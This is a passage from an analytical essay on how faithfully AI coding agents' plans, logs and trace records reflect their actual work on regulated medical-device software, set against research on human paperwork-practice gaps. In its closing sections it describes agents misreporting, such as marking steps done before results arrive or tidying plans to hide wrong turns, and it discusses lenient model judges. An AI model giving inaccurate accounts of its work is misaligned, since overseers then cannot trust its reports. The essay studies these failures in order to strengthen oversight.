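| Outputs | Intended changes, often with file names | The exact changes to each file | Approval against agreed acceptance criteria |
| Review | At most, a planned review step | Comments on the plan and the code | A documented review by qualified people |
| Verification (pump) | "Run all tests" | The one test that the agent ran, with its output | Results from the other tests, and a person who accepts them |
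| Changes | Often only the latest version | Earlier versions, and actions that departed from the plan | An assessment and approval before the change |
| Links to code | File names, in about half of public plans | The request behind each changed line | Links to requirements, tests and hazards |

Much of the last column consists of decisions that people have to make. A better harness can record that a qualified person approved the new delay, but if nobody did, more logging won't help. The harness is more useful for dates, test output and file changes, where a plan is weakest. (Manufacturers' own files have also had gaps. In another warning letter reposted by Ofni Systems, the FDA found a design history file without documented reviews.)

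"Claude Code" in the author row doesn't identify what produced a piece of work, because the model, its instructions and its tools can all change while the name stays the same. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) looked for a better identifier in the documentation of 47 platforms that teams use to deliver software and AI systems. By default, none recorded a content hash covering the model version, instructions, tools and other settings. A content hash is a short code calculated from the material it covers, so it changes whenever the material does. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models or running agents assigned version numbers by default, but these come with labels that can later point to a different version.

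The survey covers the delivery of AI systems rather than coding sessions, and it grades what vendors document, which may differ from what their products store. Still, it suggests that a manufacturer can't assume its tools will record exactly which agent did the work. Azarang also describes one delivery pipeline where the system identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the pipeline's own checks detected it.

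### AI-written records under rules made for people

The FDA's January 2026 town hall covered design files, change records and software validation, but the speakers didn't mention AI. They described the requirements in terms of what the manufacturer has to show. On that reading, a manufacturer that lets an agent draft its records has to provide the same evidence as before. The former rule required a record of the individuals who performed each verification, which suggests that a manufacturer would have to name a person even if an agent ran the tests.

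The 2024 rule lets manufacturers use automatic readers to inspect product labels, but a designated person must also examine at least a representative sample of the labels the readers have checked. The FDA explained that manufacturers had recalled devices after readers missed errors, and that readers often don't check details that differ between labels, such as expiry dates. The rule doesn't extend this requirement to records written by agents, but the reasoning carries over fairly well, since an automated check of a plan can also miss problems that nobody programmed it to look for.

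*DO-178C Traceability*, a post by the developer of a tool for regulated projects, argues that AI can generate the documents as long as ordinary scripts verify them. Scripts are good at finding requirements with no test, and they give the same result every time. But a script that checks only for links would accept an irrelevant test that the agent had linked to a requirement.

Albu and colleagues, who built one of the tools described below, cite research in which software companies thought they would need some way to store the prompts used in development. They also expect regulations such as the European Union's AI Act to push companies to credit AI clearly. Crediting an agent would help with the author row, but it wouldn't explain why anyone wanted the code.

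### Tools that link code to its origins

One approach is to build the links into tools developers already use. Stirbu and Mikkonen (2021), in *Introducing Traceability in GitHub for Medical Software Development*, made a prototype in which each user need and requirement is an entry in GitHub's issue tracker. Each pull request names the requirement it resolves, and each new test includes the requirement's number. A program updates the links automatically, so developers produce much of the regulatory paperwork during ordinary work. An agent could fill in these fields too, but "resolves requirement 7" would then be another claim by the agent that someone would have to check.

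*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) instead links code to the conversation that produced it. The tool works with Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. It saves the state of the files before and after each agent edit and stores the edit with the prompts and responses that led to it. A developer can click on a line to read the conversation behind it, along with earlier conversations that changed the same line. Some rival tools link each line to a whole session, which may cover many unrelated tasks, or to a single prompt, which may be just "go ahead".

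Tracybot would improve several rows of the table because it captures prompts as people write them and keeps earlier versions. But its links have limits that would matter in a regulated project. For Claude Code and Codex, it treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as the planning for an edit, so it could miss the start of a longer discussion. It also still credits a line to the agent after a small human edit, which it identifies by how similar the old and new text are. If a person changed only the number in the line that sets the pump's delay, Tracybot might still credit the agent with that number, the most important value in the file.

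Developers can export a conversation as a decision record, but they have to write the reasons and consequences themselves. The record's status changes from "proposed" to "accepted" when someone commits the code. This convention is sensible for ordinary software, but a regulator wouldn't treat a commit as a signed approval.

Tracybot was evaluated on whether people liked its design. Seven people saw a demonstration, and another 24 answered a survey based on screenshots. Among the survey respondents, 21 favourably rated how it represents the developer's intent, and 19 had at most two years of professional experience. None of the participants used the tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tool's links help reviewers find mistakes.

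*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses links between requirements, design diagrams and code to guide agents while they write code. Five agents share the work of refining the requirements, designing the software, coding, testing and validating. The validator maintains a graph of the links, which the other agents use to find requirements they have missed. In an example from a tourism system, the rival tool ChatDev left out the condition that the user must already be logged in. The graph should reveal this kind of gap, because the condition would have had no link to the code.

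Chen and colleagues tested TraceDev on 125 use cases in two sets. Use cases are structured descriptions of what a system should do. TraceDev's success rate, a measure of whether the code worked correctly, was 53.6% on one set and 56.8% on the other. On the first set, the reported improvements imply rates of about 23% for ChatDev and 19% for MetaGPT, another multi-agent system. This is good evidence that the whole system writes better code than those two. But the success rate doesn't measure whether the links are accurate, and an agent built the graph, so an auditor couldn't accept the graph as an independent record.

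A team that kept no links between requirements and code can try to recover them later, but the results so far are poor. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the code files that implement each requirement in three standard test projects. The true links were already known, so the researchers could measure recall (the share of true links that a method found) and precision (the share of its proposed links that were true).

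| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search for similar files, then have a model judge each one | 42.3% | 43.6% |
| One model reads all the code | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Two models argue for and against links, and a third decides | 71.0% | 24.5% |

The search method often fails because requirements and code use different words. In one use case about a tourist leaving feedback, existing methods of this kind found two of the six relevant files. A model that reads everything finds far more, but at these average rates a person would have to reject between four and five wrong links for every correct one. The debate cuts that to about three but misses more true links. Even the method with the best recall missed almost a fifth of the true links, and for the pump, the missing link could be the one between the alarm delay and the hazard it controls.

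## How faithful were the design records that people wrote?

People left gaps in design records long before agents wrote plans. The records that regulators received often fell short of the rules, so it would be unfair to judge agents only against those rules. Researchers have examined some of these records, but they mostly measured whether the trace links were complete, not whether developers had worked the way the documents implied.

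### What regulators received

Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, evaluated the trace links in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to judge a product's safety promptly. Every submission showed some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance on links, but almost all had serious deficiencies, according to Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015), in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. The table shows how the main kinds of deficiency might look in the infusion pump's file.

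| Problem | Example from the pump |
|---|---|
| Missing path | Nothing in the file connects any hazard to any test |
| Missing link | Most alarm requirements cite a test, but the ten-second limit doesn't |
| Redundant path | The limit links to the code both directly and through the design, and after a change the two routes lead to different lines |
| Poor granularity | The limit links to the whole alarm module, so the reader has to hunt for the line that sets the delay |

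Ten submissions are too few to show how common each problem was. Rempel's dissertation, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), also criticises the study for assessing the links by hand, without a systematic procedure that others could repeat. The dissertation proposes an automated method, but Mader supervised it, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival.

*Mind the Gap* (2014), the second main study, by Rempel, Mader and two colleagues, used an earlier version of that method. Their program extracts a model from a guideline, listing the types of item a project should have (such as requirements, code and tests) and the links that should exist between them. It then compares the model with the links in the project's own data and flags paths that are missing, redundant or inconsistent. The researchers applied it to seven safety-critical projects from the car, aviation, medical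 and space industries, and found that none fully conformed to its guideline.

Full conformity is a severe standard. A project can fail it by omitting one prescribed type of link, much as an agent in Oota and colleagues' study failed by missing one planned step. A missing link also doesn't mean that the work is missing. The pump's developers might have run the right test and never connected it to the requirement. The result therefore can't serve as a human adherence rate to set beside the agents' figures. It does show that even teams building safety-critical software, with a written guideline to follow, didn't produce the complete record it called for. (Mader and Cleland-Huang worked on both studies, so the two don't confirm each other independently.)

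The problem persists. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes an attempt to find what it calls quality inflation by comparing a company's documents from different phases of development. The researchers had to give up because the documents weren't adequately linked. They warn others to expect information in large projects to be scattered across many tools.

### Why the links came late

Creating links takes time, and the people who do it often don't benefit. Rempel cites a 2005 study by Arkley and Riddle in which developers saw the links as a bureaucratic nuisance that the quality team had imposed on them. In another 2005 study, by Heindl and Biffl, linking a requirement to individual methods in the code (small named blocks of instructions) took 45 minutes on average, while linking it to classes, which are larger units, took 10. At those rates, a project with 500 requirements would need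 375 hours to link them to methods and 83 to link them to classes. A team might therefore settle for coarse links or put the job off.

In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Jane Cleland-Huang reported that practitioners frequently add links as an afterthought, mainly to comply with the rules. She partly blamed certifiers, who ask for links between almost every pair of item types and give only weak reasons for each. Manufacturers then deliver some of the links, certifiers tend to accept them, and the practice continues. Another speaker, Shiva Nejati, described suppliers who had to repair gaps between safety requirements and design after the fact, at high cost and sometimes with poor results.

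Some of these gaps were deliberate. Andres Toom told the seminar about Gene-Auto, a project to build a code generator for safety-critical systems. The team didn't explicitly trace its code and test cases to the requirements, because it was still working out the requirements as it built the prototype and maintaining every link at that stage seemed to have little value. In the successor project, developers wrote the low-level requirements into the same files as the code's public interface so that they could update both together. If the first team had filled in all its links at the end, its records would have looked more complete but given a false impression of how settled the requirements had been.

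### What a late link can still show

Cleland-Huang and colleagues give two reasons why guidelines ask for trace links. The links directly help a reviewer check that the team has explored particular hazards and dealt with them in the design. Regulators also take the links as an indirect sign that the team followed good practice.

The indirect use depends on careful teams being more likely than careless ones to have good links. Suppose that 80% of careful teams and 20% of careless teams have a complete set of links. Careful teams are then four times as likely to have one, so a complete set is useful evidence that a team is careful. If the careless teams start paying someone to fill in the links just before certification, and 80% of them then have a complete set too, the links may be no worse than before, but a complete set no longer helps a regulator tell the two kinds of team apart.

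Agents could weaken this sign further. When each link took 45 minutes, a complete set at least showed that somebody had spent hundreds of hours going through the requirements. An agent can propose a complete set much faster, and Banerjee and colleagues found that many of its proposals may be wrong.

Adding links late is much less of a problem for the direct use. If the pump's risk file cites a test of the alarm, a reviewer can open the test and judge whether it covers the hazard, even if someone added the citation last week. The reviewer still needs to know when the test ran and on which version of the code.

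Cleland-Huang suggested that certifiers focus on links between hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims, and that teams capture links as a by-product of ordinary work. A harness is well placed to capture links this way. But the seminar's nineteen speakers all came from universities and companies, so its report reflects their view of what certifiers need, and a certifier might defend the longer list.

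### The case for a tidied record

Late links may not be plainly worse than links made during the work. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements make a well-known argument for documents that describe a neater process than the one that took place. They begin with the ideal behind many software methods, in which developers derive a program from its requirements as a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms. They argue that no project has ever worked like this, and that probably none will.

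They give seven reasons. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Developers learn many of the details only while building, and some of these force them to backtrack. Even if people had all the facts, they couldn't take in so many details at once. Outside events change the project. People make mistakes, bring favourite ideas from earlier work, and reuse software to save money even when it isn't ideal for the problem.

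Most of these reasons apply to agents too. Training can have the same effect on an agent as a favourite idea has on a person, as it seems to have done for Devstral-small. On a hard task, a log with no wrong turns would be surprising from either a person or an agent.

Parnas and Clements nevertheless advise developers to follow the ideal process as closely as they can and to write the documents it would have produced, which they call "faking" a rational process. Developers try to write the documents in the ideal order, starting with requirements, then the division of the program into modules, then the internal design of each module. If a fact is missing, they note the gap where the fact belongs and carry on. If they find an error, they correct the document that contains it and every later document that depends on it. The same rule applies after delivery, when a revised document must be "faked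 to look as if the change had been the original design".

The faking that Parnas and Clements recommend is less dishonest than the word suggests. They want developers to use these documents to design the system, and they don't count a decision as made until it is in them. They criticize documentation written near the end of a project, because by then developers have lived with the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted and record only small details they might forget. Their argument therefore doesn't support a design file assembled for certification in the last month, which has the same weakness.

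Later readers gain a document they can use. Parnas and Clements compare it to a published proof, which usually looks very different from the mathematician's first proof. Readers want to know whether the theorem is true, and the failed attempts would only get in their way. Software maintainers likewise want to understand the program as it is now. Parnas and Clements mention that testers were still choosing their tests from a requirements document written years earlier for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. An experiment that Mader described at Dagstuhl supports the more general point that good records help maintainers. In it, 71 people did real programming tasks, half of them with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

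Parnas and Clements make an exception to the tidying. They record every design alternative they considered and rejected, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it, because developers may wonder why they made a choice even hours later, and maintainers will have the same questions years afterwards. Perhaps by coincidence, OpenAI's ExecPlans follow both parts of this advice through their thorough revisions and their Decision Log.

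### Where a tidied record misleads

The comparison with proofs holds for only some claims in a design record. A reader can check a proof from the page, without knowing how the mathematician found it. Similarly, a maintainer can test the pump to check a documented claim that its alarm sounds eight seconds after a blockage. But nobody can confirm that the team tested the alarm before release by studying the finished design. The evidence for such claims about past events is the history that Parnas and Clements leave out.

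Suppose the pump agent first sets the delay to four seconds. The alarm then goes off whenever a patient bends an arm and briefly pinches the tube, so the agent changes the delay to eight seconds, which is still within the ten-second limit. It rewrites the plan to read "set the delay to eight seconds, to avoid false alarms from brief blockages". This is good documentation because it gives the right value and a sound reason, and a maintainer who reads it won't repeat the mistake.

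Suppose a hospital reports a false alarm, and an investigator wants to know whether anyone ever ran the pump with the four-second delay. The agent discovered the problem by running into it, and a build with the shorter delay existed for a time and could have reached a test unit. But the tidied plan makes it look as though the agent foresaw the problem. Every sentence in the plan is true, and it describes the product accurately, but it is misleading about how the product was developed.

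A list of rejected alternatives would help here, but it wouldn't be conclusive. "We considered four seconds and rejected it because of false alarms" could describe a calculation on paper, a failed experiment or a version that went to hospitals. The list may also omit plain mistakes, since a developer who typed the wrong number never considered it as an alternative. An agent that has to fill in such a list at the end can easily invent sensible options it never considered. An entry deserves more trust if the log contains a matching attempt.

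According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, regulators' guidelines call for trace links partly to show that a team designed its system in a "demonstrably rational way". A tidied record can show this if the phrase means that each part of the finished design has a good reason behind it. But if it means that the team worked through the steps in a rational order, a record that shows this perfectly should make a reader suspicious, because Parnas and Clements say that no team ever works that way.

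### Plans as resources

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave reasons to doubt that people and agents can stick to their plans, which would make tidying the record unnecessary. Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly treated a plan as a program that people carry out step by step. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) objected that describing an action as in accord with a plan is "just to say again that it is purposeful", and doesn't explain how the person decided what to do in the circumstances. People respond to events that no plan could list in advance, so the plan has to be vague enough to leave room for this. Afterwards, they can always describe what they did as fulfilling some earlier intention.

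Suchman did not conclude that plans are useless. *Planer og situert handling* (Svein, 2023) quotes a passage from her 1987 book that compares a plan to a map. A traveller uses a map, but it would be absurd to think the map controlled the traveller's movements.

The cognitive scientists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* that a system which works with explicit symbols, including representations of plans, can also respond flexibly to a changing situation. They therefore saw responsive behaviour as no reason to give up explaining action through plans and representations. Suchman answered them, and an introduction to *Plans and Situated Actions* in *The New Media Reader* cites that answer to correct a common misreading. Suchman's position is that plans exist, and that people produce them while acting and draw on them as resources, but that plans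 don't control what people do.

Auditors still have to find out what happened, whichever side of the dispute they accept. Vera and Simon were defending representations inside a mind or a program. Even if such a representation governs each action, the text in the project folder may be an old or simplified version of it.

Suchman was also writing about people, and an agent's plan can constrain its actions more than a map would, especially if the harness enforces the plan's steps. How far a plan controls an agent therefore needs testing in each set-up. If the agent treats its plan as a resource, frequent edits are normal, and an unedited plan after a long job may just mean that the agent stopped consulting it.

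A plan that the agent revised six times can be as honest as one it followed exactly, as long as the reader can tell which is which. The same is true of design files that people assemble after the fact. A file can contain links from the final month without deceiving anyone, but it becomes false evidence if it presents them as if the team had worked from them all along.

### Keeping a revised plan honest

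Three habits do most of the work: keeping the first version, dating each change and stating each deviation. Suppose that the pump agent had tried to write its failing test first and found that the simulator was missing. Its plan and log might then read as follows, with times from the computer's clock:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Plan, version 1 | The five original steps, with the user's approval |
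| 10:06 | Log | Agent tries to start the simulator and gets an error |
| 10:08 | Plan, version 2 | Edit the delay first and test it later, because the simulator is missing |
| 10:11 | Log | Agent edits the delay |
| 10:40 | Plan, version 3 | Risk file not updated; a safety engineer needs to do this |

Without version 1, a reader would think the agent had always meant to test after the edit, and would score it as following its plan. Version 1 has to be the plan as it stood before any code changed. If the user discarded a failed attempt and started again with a better plan, the record should also include the failed attempt's plan.

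The timestamps show whether the agent changed the plan before or after the action the change describes. Version 2 came before the edit, so it is evidence of a decision. If the agent had written the same words at 10:30, they would be an explanation after the fact. That explanation could still be true, and the error at 10:06 would support it, but the reader couldn't tell whether the agent had considered the risk before it changed the order.

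When the agent states a deviation, the reader doesn't have to find it. Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show that two steps had changed places, but not why. The agent's stated reason may be wrong, but in this record the reader can check it against the failed command. Version 3 is also useful because it leaves a visible gap where deleting the step would have been tidiest. This is close to Parnas and Clements' advice to note missing information where it belongs.

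A team can still keep a clean document, because ordinary version control can store the latest plan for maintainers and every earlier version for auditors with almost no extra effort. However, the team has to save the versions as the work proceeds. Some teams also combine all the commits from a piece of work into one when they merge it, which can remove the intermediate versions from the project's main history.

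A team that has no earlier versions of a plan can still label the one it has. "Reconstructed from the session log on 3 March, after the work was finished" is an acceptable heading. A maintainer who reads it will know that the steps describe what the agent did, and an auditor will know not to treat them as evidence of what anyone intended beforehand.

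## Why can paperwork pass an audit when practice differs?

Certifiers often accept trace links that a manufacturer added at the last minute, as Cleland-Huang told the Dagstuhl seminar. Outside software, hospitals, factories and an air force have all kept records that passed inspection but gave a false picture of the work, sometimes without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers have tried to explain this since the 1970s, but most of their explanations rely on facts about people that may not be true of agents.

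### Decoupling

The usual explanation for why organisations adopt formal procedures is that these help to coordinate work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) adds that organisations also adopt them because outsiders expect them. A hospital with the right departments or a manufacturer with the right safety programme looks responsible to funders, courts and the public. Looking responsible brings in money and protects the organisation from charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures improve anything.

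A general rule can be wrong for a particular job. Meyer and Rowan mention a compulsory curriculum that doesn't suit the students and a conventional treatment that makes little sense for the patient. Staff who follow such a rule do worse work, but an organisation that drops it loses standing. Many organisations therefore keep the rule on paper and let staff do what the job needs. Meyer and Rowan call this lasting gap between formal structure and daily work *decoupling*.

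In organisations whose paperwork differs from practice, Meyer and Rowan write, close inspection "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So managers keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies. Outsiders cooperate by assuming that everyone is doing their job properly. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. Employees who publicly support a procedure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, often in ways the procedure doesn't allow.

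The theory also suggests that decoupling is more likely where output is hard to inspect. A customer or a government can inspect a car for defects, so car makers have to control production fairly closely. Nobody can inspect a school leaver in the same way, and schools survive largely by having the right teachers, courses and certificates. Meyer and Rowan argued from examples like these and did not measure how common decoupling is.

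In the 1990s the accounting scholar Michael Power described an "audit explosion", in which governments and companies increasingly had to prove that they were accountable. An organisation has to document and standardise its work before anyone can audit it, and the auditor then tends to examine the documents and the system of controls instead of the work. The audit can become a ritual that reassures people whatever the state of the work.

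A procedure can also fail when everyone follows it. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice, where people don't carry out the policy, from a gap between means and ends, where they carry it out but it doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose the pump's makers require a safety engineer to review every plan an agent writes. If most plans never reach the engineer, the gap is between policy and practice. If the engineer signs every plan but has two minutes for each and never opens the code, the makers are following their policy without making the patient any safer, which is a gap between means and ends.

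Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more serious of the two, because organisations now face outside pressure to do what their policies require. They expect organisations with this gap to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals as they try to monitor activities whose effects are unclear. Their article reviews earlier research, and they argue that this gap is more common without counting cases.

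### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgery offers unusually direct evidence of the gap between policy and practice because an observer can watch the team work. The World Health Organization launched its surgical safety checklist in 2008. Teams go through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and at the end of the operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the surgical site.

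Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed operations at a children's hospital that had recorded its checklists as complete. In most operations, the team covered only about four of the 13 items. The researchers blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist, which suggests that many staff never learned what completing it involved. Observers elsewhere looked for the checklist pause before the incision in 80 cases and the check at the end in 81. Teams held 99% of these pauses and checks, but covered every item in only 13% of the pauses and 3% of the final checks.

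Those last two figures make the teams look worse than they were, as Oota and colleagues' figures do for agents, because missing one item counts as a failure. Each item came up in at least 72% of the pauses before the incision, though some items in the final check came up as rarely as 19% of the time. A tick for "checklist done" would have been accurate in nearly every case, but would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the team had covered every item.

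*Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between compliance, adherence and fidelity. Compliance means doing the checklist at all, adherence means doing every part as designed, and fidelity means doing it "with intent and meaning". A form can easily record compliance, and it can record adherence if it has a box for each item and staff fill in the boxes honestly. Fidelity is closer to reliance because it concerns whether going through the list influenced what the team did next, which no box can establish.

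Roybal and colleagues also surveyed 353 children's surgeons in North America, 38% of those they had contacted. While 93.6% reported that their institution complied with surgical checklists, only 54.7% thought that checklists improved patient safety, and only 29% said they always completed the one at the end of an operation. One complained that the checklist had grown so long that it had become "another form to complete". A hospital that keeps a procedure many of its surgeons don't believe in fits Meyer and Rowan's account.

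The same gap appeared across Colorado, where hospitals reported that surgical checklists were standard practice but a statewide survey indicated that their use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then had trained staff at ten hospitals observe which parts of the checklist teams completed. Across 854 observations, compliance fell short, and it differed between surgical specialties.

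A hospital that wants to close the gap between forms and practice may improve only the forms. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* describes a campaign at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, between April 2024 and May 2025. The director sent a letter stressing that the checklist was mandatory, managers met the heads of each department, and the hospital then audited the forms with its leadership. In a sample of 1,437 forms, average completeness rose from 78.3% to 94.7%, and completeness of the section naming the staff rose from 70.7% to 100%. Teams may well have started doing the checks more thoroughly, but staff could have produced the same improvement by filling in more boxes, and the forms alone can't show which happened.

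Checklists can still be useful. When eight hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's list, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Other changes may have contributed to this before-and-after difference, and a large programme in Michigan found no improvement in either measure. One likely reason for the mixed results is that hospitals differ in how much of the list they actually do.

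Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout, in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, found that teams at five British hospitals completed the full checklist in only 62% of cases. In those cases, the odds of a complication were more than 40% lower. If one patient in ten would otherwise have had a complication, about one in sixteen would have one with the full checklist. Partial completion brought no benefit, and neither did full completion for low-risk patients. Careful teams may be more likely both to finish checklists and to avoid complications, so the checklist itself probably doesn't account for the whole reduction. Even so, a record that doesn't show whether a checklist was fully or partly completed leaves out the difference that seems to matter most.

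### Certificates and safety audits

Hospitals mostly check their own forms, but many companies also pay an outside body for certification. ISO 9000 is a family of international quality management standards. To be certified, a company must document its procedures and satisfy an auditor that it follows them. (ISO 13485, which the FDA has adopted for medical devices, takes a similar approach.) For *ISO 9000*, Boiral (2003) held almost 50 interviews outside the workplace to learn what employees thought of this process when no manager was listening.

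Support for the standard was often superficial. Boiral sorted the respondents into "ceremonial integrators", "quality enthusiasts" and "dissidents", and concluded that certification works rather like a rite of passage, which people get through with whatever strategy suits their view of it. The enthusiasts took the system seriously, while others merely put up with it. An auditor who spoke only to enthusiasts, or only to people with a manager in the next room, would get a much more positive impression. Interviews can establish that these attitudes exist, but not how often the certified procedures and the work diverged.

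*Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* found, from 65 interviews with managers and employees at eight Spanish firms, that firms tended to adopt the standard symbolically because of internal conditions. This contradicts the common belief that they do it to satisfy outsiders.

In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) looked for intent more directly, using 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged from many separate decisions without anyone planning it. For instance, headquarters might publish a policy while each site carries on in its own way and assumes that another site is dealing with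 it.

Audits should catch gaps between paperwork and practice. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 major accident reports for places where investigators described what an audit could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure. In some cases, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. Some audits failed to prompt timely action on a known problem that was getting worse, and others left people unsure what the audit was for. Some focused more on paperwork than on operations. Others "failed silently", with auditors missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

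A sample of only accidents can't show how often audits fail, because it leaves out the audits that prevented accidents. The investigators also knew the outcome, which makes warning signs seem more obvious than they did at the time. The study is more useful as a list of ways audits can fail. Silent failure is probably the most dangerous, since managers praised by an audit have less reason to keep looking for problems than managers who were never audited.

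According to Bateman's summary in the safety magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson's related study, *Audit masquerade*, found that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster and served mainly to comfort people. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander call the general problem "probative blindness", which occurs when a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them good grounds for it.

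In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) say safety audits can fail because paperwork is produced purely for the audit, workers take no part, or auditors lack skill or independence. They also describe organisations that start to pursue a good audit score as a goal in its own right. They conclude that auditing safety management systems has become a ritual and that people should at least treat it with caution.

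### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and that QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

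The safety case missed obvious risks, even though the people who knew the design wrote it with the people responsible for the aircraft, and a third organisation was there to give an independent view. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, later said in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the work produced a large amount of paper which declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not".

Haddon-Cave's criticisms of military safety cases help to explain how so much work could miss hazards. The teams that wrote the cases assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, so they looked for supporting documents instead of hazards. They ignored problems of age, lacked vital input from the people who operated the aircraft, and dug through old records in what Haddon-Cave called "archaeological documentary exercises". The finished cases were long and obscure, and ended up as decorative "shelf-ware".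 Audits could have exposed these faults, but they covered only the process. An auditor who checks only the process can confirm that a team held its meetings and filled in its hazard forms without learning whether anybody looked at the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The military had introduced safety cases only in 2002, and Haddon-Cave told the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference that reorganisation and funding cuts had distracted the ministry in the years before. One accident can't show that safety cases in general are worthless, and faults look more obvious in hindsight. The review aimed to improve safety cases. Its 84 recommendations included renaming them "Risk Cases", which would at least have prompted writers to look for danger instead of demonstrating its absence. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six principles for the new documents, including that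 they should be succinct, proportionate, "home-grown" and "document-lite".

The pump's risk file could go wrong in the same way. If someone tells the agent to "document that the new delay is safe", it will probably search the project for supporting material and write a convincing page. An instruction to list what could go wrong with the new delay, and which of those possibilities nobody has tested, would be harder to satisfy with old documents.

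### When the factory pays the auditor

Nimrod's paperwork went wrong before the auditors arrived, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors themselves wrote the false records. Industrial plants there had to have an outside environmental auditor measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors known for reporting high readings could expect to lose business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment. Randomly chosen plants came under new rules, and the others carried on as before. Under the new rules, auditors were randomly assigned to plants instead of being picked by them, and other people took second measurements, called back-checks, to see whether the auditors' readings were right.

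The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. This clustering was itself a sign of misreporting. If the limit were 100 units and a hundred plants had honest auditors, we would expect readings on both sides of the limit rather than many at 95 or 98. But someone reading the reports one at a time would have had no reason to suspect any of them.

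Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants, which could no longer buy good readings, then cut their emissions. This cut is the best evidence here that an audit can change practice as well as paperwork, because the plants were chosen at random, which rules out most other explanations. It is less clear which change had the largest effect, because the experiment changed the auditors' assignment, their incentives and the checks on them together.

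It also complicates the advice to inspect the work instead of the documents. These auditors were supposed to measure the emissions themselves, and many still reported the wrong number. Being able to measure emissions directly wasn't enough to make their reports accurate while they had a reason to misreport and nobody checked.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Auditors rely on documents partly because observing the work takes so much time. An observer has to stand in the operating theatre for each operation they check, while one clerk can count the ticks on hundreds of forms in a day. For agents, most of this difference disappears. A reviewer can search an agent's log for a test run in seconds, and no hospital has a comparable record of what its surgical teams do. Documents are still more pleasant to read than logs, though, and advice like Google's to skip the logs encourages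 users to give up their main advantage over a hospital inspector.

Theatre staff fill in their own checklist, and the organisations behind the Nimrod wrote the argument for its safety. Agents have almost the same problem, and it may be worse, because a single model may write the plan, the tests, the ticks and the final report. If the pump agent treats the simulator as accurate for a blocked tube when it isn't, the same mistake can appear in all four.

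Agents differ most from Gujarat's auditors in motive. An agent has no client to lose, and its text can differ from its actions without any wish to please an auditor. For example, it may mark a step as done before the result comes back. Training that rewards the appearance of finished work could influence a model somewhat as a plant's payments influence an auditor, but this is a conjecture. Crilly and colleagues' emergent gaps show that people's paperwork can also differ from their practice without a motive. An auditor who is satisfied that an agent didn't intend to deceive therefore learns very little about whether its plan matches its work.

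The people around the agent do have motives. A developer with a deadline has a reason to accept "all tests pass", and a team that chooses its own language-model judge can choose one as lenient as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, perhaps without realising it. Gujarat's remedy applies directly to these people. Someone outside the team could choose the judge and recheck a random sample of its verdicts, much as back-checks tested the auditors' readings.

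Checking only that a document exists was already a weak test of people, and it is close to useless for agents. The hospital in Split needed a director's letter, a round of meetings and an audit to get its forms filled in. An agent told to leave no field empty can fill in every field on its next run without changing how it works. A section on risks or a complete set of trace links is therefore no longer a sign that somebody spent hours on it.

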